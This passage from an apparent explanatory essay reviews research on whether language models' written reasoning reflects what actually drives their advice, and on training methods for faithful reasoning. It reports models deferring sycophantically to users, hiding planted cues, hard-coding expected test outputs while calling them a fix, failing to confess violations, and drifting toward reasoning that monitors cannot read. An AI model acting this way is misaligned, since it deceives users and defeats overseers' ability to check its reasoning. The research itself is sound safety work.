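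In the hiring experiment, the personality rating gave people their advantage over the AI. Without it, participants could do little better than follow the AI's recommendation, and reading its reasoning helped them slightly because it made them follow the recommendation more often. When they had the rating, following the AI more often made them less accurate. So an owner who knows nothing about the street beyond what is in the listing may do well to read the model's reasoning and go along with it. An owner who knows about the road closure should tell the model before she reads its argument, since reading first may make her give the closure too little weight.

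Asking users about their purpose seems most promising when the result, such as a diagram or a business plan, has to match what they have in mind. The better results for creative tasks fit this pattern, though the best evidence for Nous comes from its developers' own comparisons, and it was trained with a simulated user. Shared rules seem to suit analysts who inherit each other's notebooks, because conflicting code is a real fault that a warning can catch. For a single decision, such as whether to sign a lease, nobody has shown that writing down purposes and assumptions improves the decision. The strongest reason to write them down is that doing so may bring out information the model lacks.

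### A trial with a known best choice

A trial of that idea needs a way to tell good decisions from bad ones. According to *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024), researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if they make clear which choice would have been best and give participants enough information to work it out. The hiring experiment comes close to this standard, while the studies of IntentLint and Criticality had no defined best choice.

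The researchers could invent several dozen shops and use a formula to calculate each one's profit from its rent, passing trade and local events. The model would see only the rent and passing trade. Participants would see these too, and for half of the shops they would also learn of a local event, such as a road closure. They would earn money based on the profits of the shops they chose, minus a small charge for each minute they took, so a practice could succeed only if its benefits outweighed the time it took.

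Everyone would receive the model's recommendation, but under different conditions:

- with nothing else
- with the model's reasoning
- after writing down their own assumptions, which the model wouldn't see
- after writing down the same assumptions and passing them to the model
- after the model had asked what they knew about the street

Chen and colleagues suggest studying something like the last condition, in which the AI asks for the user's knowledge before it makes a recommendation. Comparing the two conditions in which people write would show whether writing improves a person's thinking or helps only by giving the model information. In the second case, a single good question from the AI might work as well as a page of assumptions. The researchers should also measure how people and the model each perform alone, because a practice could improve on ordinary advice and still leave the pair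 worse than the model alone.

The effects are likely to be small. If people's accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a trial needs about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 points. Chen and colleagues had about 250 in each group. IntentLint had 16 participants and Criticality had 13. In each study, every participant used both of the tools being compared, which allows smaller effects to be detected with the same number of people. Even so, these studies could have detected only a much larger effect on accuracy, and neither measured accuracy.

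## Whether training and model design bring rationale and reasoning closer

Several groups have tried to train models to write more faithful rationales, but nobody has a correct account of a model's reasoning for it to imitate. Developers have to reward something they can measure instead, and a model may learn to score well on that measure without describing its reasoning any better.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts another answer

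In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) use a prediction test much like that of Mayne and colleagues as a training reward.

They add a cue to a question, such as the user's own opinion. The model answers with written reasoning, then answers the same question without the cue. A second model, the simulator, reads the first question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the second answer. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. If it is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts to make the simulator predict correctly. Training then makes successful reasoning more likely and failed reasoning less likely, by reducing

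−R log p(good) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(bad)),

where p(good) and p(bad) are the probabilities the model gives to the two versions, and R is a weight that depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator. The cycle repeats for up to six rounds.

This reward doesn't depend on whether the model follows the cue. The model can keep deferring to the user as long as its reasoning shows this. Claiming an influence that wasn't there also lowers the reward, because the simulator then predicts a change that doesn't happen.

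In one example, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was asked whether a woman was wrong to eat a doughnut her husband was saving. The user added that they thought she wasn't. Before training, the model noted this opinion in its reasoning, then argued that the offence was minor and answered no. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was unacceptable, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. When the user gives no opinion, the model answers yes, and only the reasoning it wrote after training would lead a reader to expect that.

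Measuring the improvement takes some care. On one set of questions, the cues kept back for testing changed only 16% of answers, so a simulator that always predicted no change would be right 84% of the time without detecting anything. Hase and Potts therefore score the simulator by

√(share of swayed answers it catches × share of unswayed answers it leaves alone),

which gives that lazy simulator 0. Training raised the score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. When the task was to say whether one sentence followed from another, the simulator caught 12% of swayed answers before training and 87% after, with false alarms below 3%. A simulator that saw only the question and the answer hardly improved, so the new information was in the reasoning.

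Prompting for faithful reasoning worked less well than training for it. Even with the best prompt, a large Qwen model was 25 points behind the trained version. The training also helped with cues and subjects that weren't in the training data, although it reduced answer accuracy by a point or two.

### What the simulator can't tell apart

In the later text of the doughnut example, the model first concludes that the woman was wrong and then gives way to the user. Training may have changed the model so that it actually decides this way. But it would earn the same reward if it settled on "no" immediately and then made up the change of mind for the simulator to read. The reward depends on whether the reasoning reveals the cue's effect, and a post hoc rationale can reveal it too.

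The gains were also uneven. Training on cues that favour an answer raised the score from 34% to 72%. For cues that count against an answer, such as a fake programmer's comment marking an option as incorrect, the score rose only from 53% to 57%. A model trained this way might therefore disclose that the shop owner's enthusiasm swayed it but not that a friend's warning did.

Hase and Potts also tried more varied changes, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most, or asking about different things of the same kind. They kept only the changed questions on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the correct answer, so that the simulator couldn't succeed just by answering them itself. This test is closer to what a user wants to know, and the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four sets of questions, even that gain came from the model's answers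 becoming easier to predict, with no extra help from the reasoning. Training on cues did not help with these changes either.

Every question in the experiments had two options and a one-word or one-letter answer. A lease analysis has dozens of details that might matter, some only in combination, and the recommendation may come with conditions. The experiments do not show that a model trained to mention a planted opinion in a few lines of reasoning would also report what shaped three pages of advice.

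### Making the answer pass through the text

Jia and colleagues, who defined sufficient, complete and necessary chains of thought, try to make a model's answer depend on its written reasoning without scoring that reasoning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a question, a program rewards the correct ones, and an update to the model's weights makes those responses more likely. Jia and colleagues change only how the weights are updated.

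They compare four ways of doing this. The first hides the question from the answer during the update, so that the answer has to draw on the reasoning. The second hides it only when calculating the weight changes. The third disturbs the activations for the question, which makes relying on them directly risky. The fourth, CoT Gradient, is the most consistent. It lets only the network's computation at the reasoning tokens change the weights.

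To measure necessity, they calculate gₜ, the sensitivity of the answer to a small change in the numbers that represent token t. The score is the reasoning's share of the total:

sum of gₜ over the reasoning / sum of gₜ over the question, reasoning and answer.

If the three parts contribute 30, 60 and 10, the score is 0.6. The question's share, here 0.3, measures how far the answer bypasses the reasoning.

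In Jia and colleagues' first experiment, a small model did arithmetic with a hint that "a Stanford professor guessed" a number. The hint was correct 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model followed wrong hints more and more often, but the hinted number seldom appeared in its reasoning. All four methods made it appear much more often. This is a weak measure of disclosure, because a model that solves the problem correctly will write the hinted number whenever the hint is right. The researchers therefore also changed the number, either in the question or in the reasoning, and compared the effects on the answer. Under ordinary training, changing it in the question increasingly had a larger effect than changing it in the reasoning. With three of the four methods, changing it in the reasoning had at least about as much effect as changing it in the question.

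In the second experiment, models had to repair faulty programs, and the reward depended only on tests they could see. Under every method, the repaired programs ended up passing nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of hidden ones, because the models had learned to write out a table of the expected answers. After ordinary training, the models discussed possible bugs in their reasoning and almost never included the table there. With three of the methods, they usually included it. They still cheated, and in an example from Jia and colleagues, the model introduces the table in its reasoning as "a corrected version", so a reader has to recognise the cheat from the code.

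This approach doesn't help reveal a cue that influences the advice through the written reasoning, as Zaman and Srivastava found cues can. If "dream come true" leads the model to write only arguments for the lease, the reasoning could be sufficient, complete and necessary without mentioning the phrase. Jia and colleagues' approach can make a correction to the written arguments more likely to change the advice, which is valuable, but the shop owner would still not know why the arguments were so one-sided.

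### Holding a model to the reasons it states

Pres, Li, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, treat faithfulness as agreement between what a model says about its behaviour and what it does. If its reasoning says that low rent decided the matter, the test is to raise the rent and ask again. They would add a score φ to the usual training goal L, which becomes

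L + λ × (average of φ),

where φ is 0 when statement and behaviour agree and −1 when they don't, and λ sets how much agreement counts.

If the model still recommends signing at the higher rent, training can remove the inconsistency by changing the model's explanation, so that it stops citing the rent, or by changing its behaviour, so that it bases its advice on the rent. Pres and colleagues discuss both approaches. The second might suit the owner better, provided the stated reason was a good one.

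They acknowledge that a model could also score well by giving answers too cautious to contradict, such as "it depends on your circumstances", so they keep L in the formula because it can reward helpful and specific answers. They also cite work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training amplified a model's tendency to agree with users. Consistency alone cannot rule this out, because a model that always tells users what they want to hear may describe itself accurately.

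Testing only the factors named in the reasoning will also miss the ones left out. Raising the rent might confirm that rent matters, but the effect of "dream come true" goes untested because nobody had a reason to vary that phrase. The paper proposes a framework and reports no new experiments, so the best evidence for the framework comes from methods such as the one by Hase and Potts, which the paper treats as a special case.

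### A separate, honest report

A model that gains reward by breaking a rule has little incentive to say so in the same answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward the admission separately. After answering, the model writes a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. Another model scores the confession for honesty alone, and the score never affects the reward for the answer. OpenAI's researchers, whom Willison (2026) quotes, compare this to an anonymous tip line where culprits can collect a reward for turning themselves in and also keep what they gained.

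OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If it broke instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

Another experiment offers evidence on whether models merely learn to satisfy the scorer. OpenAI deliberately used weak judges to reward both a model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, whose scores rose with the weak judge but fell with a stronger one. Its confessions still became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI suggests that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a coherent story.

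That explanation works best where there is evidence to point to. In one example, the model labelled its sentences as having 12 or 18 words, as the user had asked, and later confessed that the counts were wrong, which anyone can check. When a model explains a lease recommendation, nothing in the conversation shows whether the user's enthusiasm affected it, and the model could cite passing trade as easily as the true reason. OpenAI also found that most failures to confess occurred when the model hadn't realised it had done anything wrong, which could easily happen with an influence of this kind. A confession covers whether the model followed instructions, but the owner wants to know what influenced its advice.

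### Rewards that pull the other way

Jia and colleagues' third experiment shows that rewarding only answers can make reasoning less informative even when training gives the model nothing to hide. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without hints and tested it on 1,000 new ones with wrong hints added. When the model followed a hint, its reasoning reflected that hint less and less as ordinary training continued. With CoT Gradient, the model was just as accurate and followed wrong hints about as often, but by a loose measure about 90% of its reasoning reflected the hints it followed, and a stricter measure held steady.

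Rewarding reasoning for how it looks may do more damage. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, points to work by his OpenAI colleague Bowen Baker suggesting that if developers base rewards on a monitor's assessment of the reasoning, the reasoning becomes less useful for monitoring. If training penalises the sentence "I will agree with the user", the model can stop writing it and still agree. Korbak thinks developers may also apply this pressure indirectly, without scoring the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues note that when a model reasons step by step only because a prompt asks it to, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output.

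Counterfactual simulation training also rewards the wording of the reasoning, but for helping the simulator rather than for looking good. These two aims can conflict. A user who reads that the model adjusted its answer to please her will probably rate the response lower, and further training on such ratings could remove the admission but keep the flattery. Hase and Potts did not combine their method with other rewards, so their results don't show whether the admissions would persist under such training.

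### Computation that leaves no text

The design of the network also matters, because a model needs to write only the steps it can't complete internally. A looped transformer runs its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. The four-layer network that had to do ten rounds of doubling and subtracting needed to write 67 and 1,027 before its answer. With two loops, it can do eight rounds before it writes anything, so it needs to write only 1,027. With three loops, it can do all ten rounds internally, so anything it wrote about the intermediate results would be optional.

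Raschka points out that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning, and that a larger model may also need fewer written steps. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes measuring how long a series of dependent computations can run without passing through readable language. Reused layers and extra layers would then be measured on the same scale.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September, reports that the chain of thought of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is less monitorable than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. The same week, Fortune (2026) relayed a report by the technology publication The Information that Astra uses a looped design. Neither the safety overview nor the account of training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions such a design. According to Fortune, OpenAI's researchers said that the company had limited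 its use of the technique, which comes closer to confirming the report. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a statement quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Astra is not evidence of what loops do. Pachocki attributed the decline in monitorability to causes other than the architecture, and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI is confident that architectural changes weren't responsible. It also reports that the decline goes along with the model's ability to do tasks without first writing out its reasoning. If so, we would expect a decline even without loops, based on the working-memory argument.

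### When the training moves on

A developer could test whether faithfulness training helps with real advice by training two copies of one model. Both would receive the usual rewards for correct and helpful answers, and one would also receive faithfulness training on short questions with planted cues. Both would then write long recommendations on matters such as leases and job offers. The requests would contain details unlike the planted cues, including warnings as well as hopeful phrases. The developer would run each request many times with and without each detail to see which details changed the advice. People would then read the rationales in place of the simulator used in training, because the model might have learned to write for that simulator.

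Suppose the ordinary copy cites "dream come true" as a reason in 10% of its rationales when the phrase changed the recommendation and in 5% when it made no difference. If the other copy's figures were 70% and 5%, the training would have taught it to cite the phrase mainly when it had changed the recommendation, which would be useful to the owner. If they were 70% and 60%, it would have learned to cite anything resembling a cue, whether or not it had made a difference. If they were 12% and 5%, it would have learned only to pass short tests.

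The developer would then train both copies further on users' ratings alone and repeat the measurement. If the result fell from 70% back to 10%, the developer would have to keep rewarding faithful reasoning for as long as it trained the model.
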